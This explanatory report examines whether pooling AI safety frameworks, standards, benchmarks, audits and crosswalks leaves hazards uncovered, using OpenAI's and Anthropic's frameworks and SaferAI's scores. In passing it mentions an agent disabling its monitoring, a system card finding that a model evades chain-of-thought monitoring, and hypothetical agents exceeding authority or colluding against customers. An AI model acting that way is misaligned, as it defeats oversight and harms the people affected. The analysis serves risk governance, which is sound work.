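# Whether combining AI safety frameworks, benchmarks and audits leaves hazards uncovered

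## How developers assemble safety controls from several sources

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run safety programmes to keep those models from causing severe harm. The harm might start with a user, such as someone who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon, or with the model itself, such as a software agent that switches off the systems monitoring it. A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of an AI system that can lead to harm, and a *control* is a measure that prevents the hazard or limits the damage. Controls include a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens and a rule that two people must approve any access to the model's files.

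No single rulebook lists all the controls a developer needs, so developers take them from published sources: their own safety policies, competitors' policies, laws, international standards, benchmarks and audit schemes. Different bodies wrote these at different times and for different purposes. A developer may cite a dozen respected documents and still have no control for a serious hazard that each of them omits or covers only in part. Whether that happens depends first on what the sources are and what the developer takes from each.

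### What each kind of source supplies

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Its core is a set of promises that if a model proves to have a specified dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will have specified safeguards in place before going further. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the format in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the company's model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and build ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's policy, that rating calls for stronger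 safeguards.

Management standards cover how an organisation handles AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system". A company that follows it has an AI policy, names the people responsible, assesses risks at planned intervals, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, offers voluntary guidance under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Both describe a process for setting limits on risk but don't specify the limits themselves. A company could follow the process fully and still set the wrong limit on how much help its AI gives with pathogens.

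Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to judge how close a model is to a threshold, but the step from score to judgement is rarely simple. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because they may miss emerging risks or be too conservative. Instead, it asked its staff for a positive argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. When Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting difficult and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

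Audits and certificates provide attestation, in which an outsider vouches for a specific claim. That claim can be narrow. A SOC 2 Type II report, common among software companies, gives an accountant's opinion on whether a company's data-handling controls worked over a period of months. Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy, and specifies that the review will not assess outcomes.

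A safety case combines the other sources into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers relied on safety cases in nuclear power and railways long before their use in AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) largely takes this form. Its argument about models with bad goals of their own has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The argument depends heavily on this claim, because evidence about the threats Anthropic listed proves little about any it failed to list.

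### Why developers combine them

Each kind of source lacks something that another has. Developers need tests to tell whether a model has reached a threshold, and a test result doesn't oblige anyone to act until someone has set a threshold. Neither thresholds nor tests help if a thief can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Protecting weights is largely ordinary information security, so developers reasonably reuse that field's standards, which were mature before anyone worried about frontier AI. For example, the security plans that Anthropic set out in October 2024 drew on standards that are not specific to AI. The plans included a risk council with an approach aligned to ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, and checks on the origin of software packages that draw on an industry scheme called SLSA.

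Developers also borrow openly from one another. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it hoped other companies would draw on its policy when they wrote theirs. In the current version, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard against one of its priority risks if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and it could match it at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

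The law is another source of safety controls. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, roughly those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it or face civil penalties. The framework must cover, among other things, capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of third-party assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and the risks of using models inside the company. It must also describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute does not specify which standards count or how much of each a developer must adopt. On its face, the clause requires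 only a description, so a developer that had adopted very little from the standards could comply by describing that accurately.

The European Union arrived at something similar through its AI Act, which places obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for a provider to show that it meets them. Independent experts whom the Commission had appointed led the drafting of the part that concerns severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*; the final text of the *Code of Practice* (2025) dates from 10 July 2025. Signatories commit to a safety and security framework, and the Code specifies four systemic risks for them to address:

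- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and accidents
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people

These four are a minimum. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories must also follow a structured process to list the systemic risks their model may pose. They set a clear and measurable threshold of acceptable risk for each one, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Under the requirements described in its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), they may go on to develop, release or use the model only if they find its risks acceptable, and they must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation.

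Companies can start from an example framework that METR (2025) wrote for a hypothetical developer. It draws primarily on the Code's safety and security chapter and secondarily on elements common to existing company policies. METR put the text in the public domain, so anyone may copy it, but cautioned that it might not fully adhere to the Code.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is a good example because the company names the sources it used. The twenty-page document is both the framework that SB 53 requires in California and the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework in the EU. Outside readers can therefore see the full California framework but only a summary of the EU one. The document's four risk categories match those in the Code. OpenAI uses the other sources at different points and gives them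 different weight.

| Source | What it is | What OpenAI takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard for managing AI within an organisation | General guidance on risk management |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US guidance | General guidance on risk management |
| METR's 2023 proposal | Model for company policies with capability thresholds | The general approach of tying safeguards to capabilities |
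| ISO 27001 | Standard for managing information security | The security programme, with certification |
| ISO 27017, 27018 and 27701 | Companion standards on cloud security, personal data in the cloud and privacy management | Alignment of the security and privacy programme |
| SOC 2 Type II | Accountant's report on controls over a period | Outside checks on security controls |

OpenAI's wording shows how firmly it ties its approach to each source. Its approach to frontier risk is "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework and "draws on" METR's proposal. It mentions certification and external audits only in the chapter on security. ISO 42001 and the NIST framework appear in a single sentence of the introduction, and OpenAI provides no crosswalk (a table matching the provisions of one source to those of another). A reader therefore cannot trace any procedure back to ISO 42001 or tell which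 parts of the standard OpenAI left out. This gives only a thin answer to California's question about how a developer incorporates standards.

To assess a model, OpenAI identifies risks from its own research and from the advice of academics, governments and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, then sorts capabilities into tiers. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public resources do, or materially helps with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model substantially strengthens small organisations, for example by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. A Tier 3 model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI later described Astra in similar terms.

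Before release, OpenAI runs evaluations that measure proxies for these abilities, and it sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a new tier. Some evaluations can also help rule a tier out. A high score does not prove that the model has reached the tier, so the company weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to elicit dangerous behaviour and costly third-party tests, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. In some cases it has treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule that out. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI adds safeguards or does not deploy the model. It also records why it finds the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, which amounts to a small safety case.

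OpenAI's tiers are more developed for some of the four categories than for others. It has worked-out tiers for cyber offence and CBRN, although its CBRN safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats, and it is still developing threat models for nuclear and radiological ones. Its tiers for loss of control are "exploratory" except those for AI that improves itself, and it has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. The argument has some force, because an influence operation is easier to detect from patterns across many accounts than from one model's answers. But relying on monitoring is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement of a measurable threshold for each identified risk, unless the unpublished framework behind the summary sets one for manipulation.

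OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a safety policy that long predates its Frontier Governance Framework and concentrates on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as an application of the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The older policy may go beyond the law, may define catastrophic risk differently, and does not depend on legal thresholds of computing power. The newer one is wider in some respects, with categories for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as such. But it applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

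A result from November 2026 falls under only one of the two lists. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the company's newer models on the three Tracked Categories. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct) better than its predecessor did. None of the Tracked Categories covers evading oversight. The loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework do, and Tier 2 mentions this ability, but OpenAI calls that part of the scale provisional.

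Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the underlying Preparedness Framework after Astra came near the critical cyber threshold. The system card published three months later still used the old categories. OpenAI has committed to keep the Frontier Governance Framework in line with its policies and to reassess it at least once a year, so a new Preparedness Framework should eventually lead to changes in that legal document too.

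### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic splits its commitments in a similar way and explains why more fully. It writes that its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026, is "not designed to be comprehensive". The policy covers the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritises, while legal duties that exceed or differ from it go into separate documents. The main one is the Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says this framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, but none specifically for cyber offence. It also lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another, and the company says it cannot commit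 to following the recommendations unilaterally. Including them in a list of Anthropic's controls would therefore overstate what it has promised.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reprints complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker supplement to the voluntary policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the use of models inside the company. The voluntary policy does cover this use, since its threshold for misaligned AI mostly concerns, for the near term, systems used heavily within AI companies. The August Risk Report also examines harm from internal use at length. If Calvin is right about the compliance framework, the controls on that hazard depend on a voluntary policy that Anthropic can change with the approval of its own board. Anthropic issued five new versions of that policy between February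 and July 2026.

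## What it takes for a hazard to be covered

Anthropic's August Risk Report examines harm from models used inside the company, but examining a hazard doesn't prevent it. To find out whether its sources protect against a hazard, a developer has to look for more than the hazard's name. A set of sources *covers* a hazard if four things are true:

1. At least one source names the hazard.
2. The hazard has a control.
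3. There is evidence that the control works.
4. The hazard arises only within the conditions to which the control and the evidence apply.

The fourth part concerns *scope conditions*, such as the type of user or deployment, outside which a provision or test result does not apply.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), engineers in older safety fields must similarly show that they have identified, quantified, mitigated and verified the risks. Their safety case must also define the system's boundary, which for an AI system includes the model, the software around it, the tools it can use and the environment in which it runs. Without a boundary, nobody can check whether a control works, because nobody knows which conditions it has to handle.

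### Passing one part and failing the next

Many companies don't even name the hazard. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 AI risks. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The study counted a risk as acknowledged even if the company described no response to it. The figures leave out several leading developers that are not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk that it never mentions in public.

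A developer can also have plenty of controls without knowing which hazards they address. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including NIST's guidance on generative AI and a draft of the EU Code of Practice. Seven documents explicitly matched their mitigations to risks, two did so only implicitly, and four did not. The six documents without explicit matches supplied 292 of the 831 mitigations, so a developer that borrows from them has to work out for itself which risks many of the measures address. The term "red teaming", which roughly means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, also refers to different methods, threats and responsible people in different documents. Two documents that both require it may therefore require quite different work.

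An earlier version of Anthropic's policy is an example of a control without evidence. In it, Anthropic named the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals and promised that, once a model could fully automate a junior researcher's work, it would explain how it had reduced that risk to an acceptable level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that version 10% on evidence that its measures against this risk would be enough. The policy set no standard for those measures, so Anthropic could not show that they met one.

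Evidence can fail in two ways, and *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, lists both as risks in their own right. In "incorrect risk testing", the tester picks a metric that measures the wrong risk or only part of the right one, so the hazard does not meet the third part of the definition. In "unrepresentative risk testing", the test inputs differ from those the system will receive in use. The evidence may be sound for the test conditions, but the hazard does not meet the fourth part.

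The scope of a deployment can also change after the developer has covered its hazards. The review of DeepMind's safety case recommends reassessment whenever the model or the scope of its deployment changes. If a developer gives a chatbot access to email without repeating its tests, hazards that were covered before may now arise in conditions that nobody examined, even though every control is still in place.

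### Pooled coverage needs a complete list

Let C₁ be the set of hazards that the first source covers, C₂ the set that the second covers, and so on. The *pooled coverage* of n sources is the union of these sets:

C = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

A hazard belongs to the union of the sources if at least one source covers it. Adding a source can never shrink the union, which is the simplest argument for combining sources.

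The union can understate what a careful combination covers, because the four parts may come from different documents. Suppose a company's policy names the theft of model weights, an ISO standard supplies access controls, and an accountant's report supplies evidence that the controls work. None of the three documents covers theft by itself, so theft is missing from the union. The company can fairly add it after checking that the accountant examined those particular controls on the machines that hold the weights.

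A percentage is harder to justify because calculating it requires knowing how many serious hazards exist. Suppose a developer lists 20 serious hazards, finds that its sources cover 18 of them, and reports 90% coverage. If there are ten more serious hazards that neither the list nor the sources include, the true figure is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and the developer's calculation would not reveal the difference. Compiling the list from the sources themselves makes this worse, because any hazard that all the sources omit will also be missing from the list.

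*Unmitigated?* measures coverage as a share of the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which its compilers drew from 74 existing frameworks. Using the same list for every company is a sensible way to compare them, but the list may omit some hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers it unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls a full list before operation infeasible, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only through testing that resembles deployment.

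Combining lists of controls can also leave gaps. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) compared what organisations did after real AI incidents with the classification that Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues had built from 831 mitigations in 13 frameworks. It added new categories for measures that the classification had missed.

Even with a perfect list, the percentage of hazards covered gives every hazard the same weight. A developer could raise its score by covering several minor hazards and leaving the worst one uncovered. In the survey of large companies, five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Almost no company acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which a panel of 272 experts had placed among the risks likely to cause the most severe harm. The percentage also depends on how finely the list is divided. For example, "theft of weights" could count as one hazard, or as five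 if each storage site is listed separately.

### What a filled cell in a crosswalk proves

Developers and consultants often compare sources with a matching table called a crosswalk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lacks one. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists several for its AI Risk Management Framework, including one with the proposed EU AI Act and one with AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework.

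*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for building a table that maps provisions between documents in cybersecurity and privacy. The mapper first writes down who will use the table, for what purpose, which kinds of provision it will compare and how exhaustive it will be. The mapper then decides how to describe the relationship between two provisions. Finally, a subject expert judges each pair and ideally records the reason.

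The second step largely determines what a reader can conclude. In the plainest style, a match means only that two provisions are related. A more informative style, borrowed from set theory, records whether one provision is a subset or superset of the other, equal to it, overlapping with it or unrelated to it. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework includes a provision on managing and protecting physical access to assets, and its Privacy Framework includes one on managing physical access to data and devices. NIST recorded the cybersecurity provision as a superset of the privacy provision, so a company that satisfies the privacy provision may have done only part of what the cybersecurity provision requires. A crosswalk in the plainest style would show the match but not this difference.

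NIST publishes a crosswalk that pairs provisions of its AI framework with related ones in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One of the NIST provisions, Measure 2.6, requires among other things that a system be "demonstrated to be safe" before deployment, with a remaining risk no higher than the organisation tolerates. The matching ISO items cover event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. All of these could help demonstrate safety, but a company could keep excellent logs and assess risks on schedule while its system remained unsafe. The pairing shows that an expert saw a connection between the provisions, not that satisfying one satisfies the other, let alone that any company has a working control.

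Matches between risks have the same problem. The *AI Risk Atlas* links its entry on hallucination, where a model produces false content, to an entry on "overreliance" in a list by OWASP, a software security group. The two are related, but hallucination is a fault in the model's output, while overreliance is a user's misplaced trust in that output. The Atlas also has its own separate entry for over-reliance. A developer that treated the linked entries as the same risk might reduce the number of false answers, mark both risks as covered and do nothing for users who believe the false answers that remain.

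Crosswalks are still worth building, mainly because they save work. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, reconciles ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act by sorting their provisions into eight domains, such as data governance, human oversight and monitoring after release. An organisation can then keep one register of controls, with each entry linked to every provision it serves. In one of Dhiman's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to decide which scans a radiologist should look at first. A single record showing that the radiologist still makes the decisions can serve the EU AI Act's article on human oversight and the corresponding parts of the other two documents, so three separate teams don't each have to write it up.

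The other benefit of mapping is that requirements without a match show up as empty cells. If a law requires incident reports and nothing in a company's chosen standard matches, someone can see the gap and fill it. An empty cell is a reason to read both documents, but it doesn't prove there is a gap. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record the strongest direct relationships and leave out tenuous ones, so a cell may be empty because the mapper thought the connection too weak to include.

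Dhiman considers the usual crosswalks incomplete and, in places, misleading, because they make the three documents look more interchangeable than they are. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, whereas the EU law places duties on particular systems and on the companies that supply or use them. An organisation-wide control may therefore meet the standard without meeting a legal duty about a specific system's training data. An ISO certificate also does not establish compliance with the law. The same system can be high-risk under the law because of its intended use, yet have little remaining risk when assessed under the NIST framework. Dhiman recommends keeping both verdicts on file instead of averaging them. Dhiman is the scheme's only author and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated it in the field.

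A more basic limit is that a crosswalk of provisions cannot reveal a hazard that all its sources omit. Each row starts with something in at least one source, so such a hazard has no row and leaves no empty cell. Dhiman's reconciliation has this limit because, as he finds, all three documents only partially cover general-purpose AI and agents, and matching them to one another cannot supply what they all lack.

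West, Hubbard and Friedman, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, compared ISO/IEC 42001, AI Verify and the NIST framework under NIST's four headings and concluded that such frameworks complement each other. That is a good reason to use more than one, but they could all still miss the same hazard. The three also urged the frameworks' developers to address emerging gaps.

The *AI Risk Atlas* is closer to what a developer needs because its entries are risks. IBM's accompanying software links them to other organisations' risk lists and to possible mitigations, including automatic detectors and recommended procedures. IBM also invites others to link benchmarks to the risks. A user can start from a risk and look for a control and a test, which removes much of the clerical work in the first three parts of coverage. Someone still has to check that the test measures the right thing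 and that its conditions match the developer's system.

### Three sources and six hazards

A hypothetical example makes the difference between a filled cell and a covered hazard easier to see. An invented developer combines three sources:

- a frontier safety framework that applies only to models it has released to outside customers
- a refusal benchmark that sends the model one harmful request at a time and records whether it refuses
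- a security certificate for its production environment, the servers that run the public product

The table compares these sources on six hazards, on the assumption that the developer does everything the sources require and the model passes the benchmark. A dash means that the source does not address the hazard.

| Hazard | Framework | Benchmark | Certificate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
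| Pathogen help through the public product | Names it; requires refusal training and a filter | Model refuses single requests | – | Scope: requests spread over several messages |
| Theft of model weights | Names it; requires access controls | – | Auditor confirms the controls on production servers | Scope: copies on research servers |
| Internal research agent exceeding its authority | Names loss of control, with controls for released models only | – | – | Control: none for agents inside the company |
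| Mass manipulation | Names it; requires monitoring of accounts | – | – | Evidence: nobody has tested the monitoring |
| Harmful advice over a long conversation | – | Names harmful advice; model refuses single requests | – | Scope: conversations longer than one message |
| Harmful dealings between two firms' agents | – | – | – | Name: no source mentions it |

The combination covers five of the six hazards (83%) if at least one filled cell in a hazard's row counts as coverage, but it covers none of them completely under the four-part definition.

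The first row comes closest to being covered. The framework names the hazard and supplies the controls, the benchmark supplies evidence, and all of it concerns the public product. But the benchmark results don't cover a user who asks for a dangerous procedure over ten innocent-looking messages. If the developer renamed the hazard "pathogen help in reply to a single request", the row would pass and the developer's score would rise to one in six, although nobody would be any safer.

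Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. The developer could extend the certificate to its research servers and buy a benchmark with longer conversations. It would need new controls to protect against its own research agent, because nothing in the three sources applies to that hazard. The developer would not know to look for the last hazard, in which, for example, one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent agree to a deal that harms both companies' customers.

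### The argument that a combination is complete

A developer that thinks its combination leaves nothing out is relying, usually without writing it down, on an argument with four premises:

1. The pooled list contains every serious hazard.
2. Each listed hazard has a control that is shown to work.
3. The conditions that each control relies on hold in the combined system.
4. The controls create no new hazards together and do not fail together.

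Therefore, the combination leaves no serious hazard uncovered.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so a critic has to dispute at least one of them. Each premise covers every hazard or every control, so one serious exception is enough to refute it. A developer may reply that it claimed only that several sources protect better than one. That weaker claim is often right, but it gives no assurance about the hazards that remain.

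The first three premises correspond to the four parts of coverage, because the second premise includes both control and evidence. In the hypothetical example, the two firms' agents are an exception to the first premise. The internal research agent is an exception to the second because it lacks a control, and mass manipulation is another because it lacks evidence. The other three hazards are exceptions to the third, because the tests or audits assume short exchanges or production servers and the real system isn't limited to those. Engineers in other fields write such assumptions down in assume–guarantee contracts, which state what a component will do if its surroundings meet certain conditions.

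The table cannot test the fourth premise because it considers each hazard separately. For example, the developer's security programme might delete chat logs after 30 days to limit what a thief could steal, while its monitoring for mass manipulation needs three months of logs to detect a slow campaign. Both controls would work as specified, but together they would leave the campaign undetected. The filter and the monitoring might also run on the same underlying model, so that one disguised request gets past both. Methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for hazards in the interactions between parts of a system.

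Read strictly, the first premise already lists any hazard that the controls create together, which makes half of the fourth premise redundant. In practice, the sources' lists were written separately, before anyone had combined the controls. Adding a source can create new hazards, although it never removes any from the set that the sources cover.

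## What the published frameworks cover when pooled

The first premise in the argument for completeness is that the pooled list contains every serious hazard. Company safety frameworks are a natural place to start checking this, because many developers have published one and they all address much the same dangers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best parts of all twelve.

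The researchers used 65 criteria, each describing something a careful developer might promise in writing, such as testing its models at fixed intervals or making one executive responsible for risk. They adapted the criteria from industries with decades of experience managing danger, including nuclear power and aviation. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the company's decisions about them. Within each dimension, some criteria count more than others.

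The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

### The best of twelve frameworks

SaferAI calls the score of the imaginary best-of-everything framework the "peer ceiling". To compute it, the researchers took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and averaged those scores using the same weights as before. Let sᵢₖ be company i's score on criterion k, and let wₖ be the weight of that criterion, with all the weights adding up to 1. Company i's overall score Sᵢ and the peer ceiling P are then:

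Sᵢ = Σₖ wₖ sᵢₖ

P = Σₖ wₖ maxᵢ sᵢₖ

Suppose there were only two criteria, audits and testing, with equal weight. One company scores 90% on audits and 10% on testing, and another scores 10% on audits and 70% on testing. Their overall scores are 50% and 40%, but the peer ceiling is 80%, because a third company could copy the first's audits and the second's testing. The gap between the ceiling and the best single company's score, here 30 percentage points, shows how much pooling adds. The gap would be zero if one company were best on both criteria.

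| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling | Gain over the best company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 15 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 11 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 13 points |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 26 points |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% | 20 points |

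Pooling helps most with governance, because the companies have set up different bodies and procedures. G42, an AI company that works closely with the government of the United Arab Emirates, has a formal risk committee of senior managers, and no other company scores above 25% for that. OpenAI has an internal group that reviews safety evidence and advises its leaders. Anthropic has a trust outside its board that it consults on changes to its policy, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. One developer could plausibly adopt all of these. It would also have to look beyond the best-known companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), because others achieved the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

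The gain is smallest for risk analysis, where the pooled framework reaches only 39%. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, but that good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If that's right, a developer can fix much of its governance by copying other industries, but someone still has to invent the missing methods of risk analysis.

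The peer ceiling is only a rough measure of what pooling would achieve. When two frameworks each meet a criterion in part, it takes the higher score, although a developer might score higher still by combining them. Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, and xAI quantifies the misuse it wants to prevent as causing more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. A framework with both might deserve more than the 75% that Meta received. On the other hand, the ceiling assumes that commitments written for different companies would work together in one framework, and SaferAI acknowledges that they may not transfer. The governance part of the ceiling also depends partly on a framework the assessors helped write, because G42 sets or shares the highest score on several governance criteria and SaferAI disclosed that it had contributed to G42's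 framework.

Most of the criteria behind the 54% ceiling concern how a company manages risks, so the figure doesn't measure the share of hazards that the pooled frameworks cover. A company could score well on committees, audits and reporting while leaving a serious hazard off its list.

The study scored written commitments, but a company may do more in private than it promises in public, or it may break its promises. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI also scored whether a commitment exists, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold that it had set far too high. The criteria are deliberately aspirational, which makes a low score less damning than it looks for such a young industry. The study assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025. The version released in February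 2026 dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally, so Anthropic's scores, and perhaps the ceiling, would be different today.

Changes to a framework matter to developers that borrow from it. Between two versions of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". In August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many of its commitments. A developer that copied the earlier wording now has a stronger commitment than the company it copied, but one that only cites "xAI's framework" may not realise that its own commitment has weakened.

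### Gaps that all twelve share

Pooling the frameworks cannot raise the score on a criterion that every company fails. Before release, a developer can look for new kinds of risk through open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model's behavior without working from a list of known dangers. Nine companies scored 0% on this and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve describes a process for finding new risks, so the pooled score is also 10%.

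The companies do somewhat better at finding new hazards after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for having an internal process to identify new areas of risk, and Meta scored 75% for its plan to add new risks to its assessments. A developer that borrowed from both would have some chance of noticing a hazard once people were using its model. But Meta's plan takes effect only if the model can carry out a harmful scenario from start to finish, so it could miss a model that supplies one crucial step. Looking for hazards after release is also too late for irreversible harms.

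OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, set up a dedicated workstream to find "unknown unknowns" and add new categories of risk to the company's list. By the time SaferAI scored OpenAI's later version, no company, including OpenAI, had an equivalent commitment. The twelve companies could have adopted methods for open-ended red teaming that had been available in the research literature since at least 2022.

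All twelve frameworks scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. None scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. For measures against loss of control, the median was 6% and the best score was OpenAI's 30%. Under the four-part definition of coverage, most of the frameworks name loss of control in some form, but even the best has limited controls and evidence.

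### What standards and other lists add

The case for combining sources is stronger when they are of different kinds. The Oxford-led study *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. Its main examples were ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It also drew on standards from fields such as medical devices.

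A comparison of AI safety frameworks with risk management standards found that each makes explicit what the other tends to leave out. The frameworks name specific dangerous capabilities and specify when to test for them. Some include channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly addresses, and some provide for outsiders to test the safeguards, which is rare in risk management standards. But the frameworks often don't define risk, explain why they set a threshold at a particular level, or translate test results into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards call for all of this, and they also stress that a company must give its risk managers enough resources, which most of the frameworks address vaguely or not at all.

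Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can automate an attack on a small company's network. A developer that follows only the framework knows what to test for but may not be able to explain why it chose that threshold. The standards add a sound procedure, which requires the developer to state how much risk it will accept and show that the threshold keeps the risk below that level. The standards don't specify which cyber capabilities to look for, however, so in this case following both is clearly better than following either alone.

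Standards could also help developers look for new risks, because they call for systematic and comprehensive risk identification, but they are often abstract. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most standards for managing AI risk were designed for narrow AI systems, before general-purpose ones arrived. A developer that adds these standards to its frameworks therefore must look for new hazards but gets little guidance on how to find them in a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to explain how their process accounts for new and emergent risks.

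Pooling mitigations has similar benefits and limits. Saeri and colleagues sorted 831 mitigations from 13 documents into 23 types. Rules against conflicts of interest, which protect safety decisions from people who would profit by ignoring them, appeared in only three documents, so a developer that relied on the other ten would have found none.

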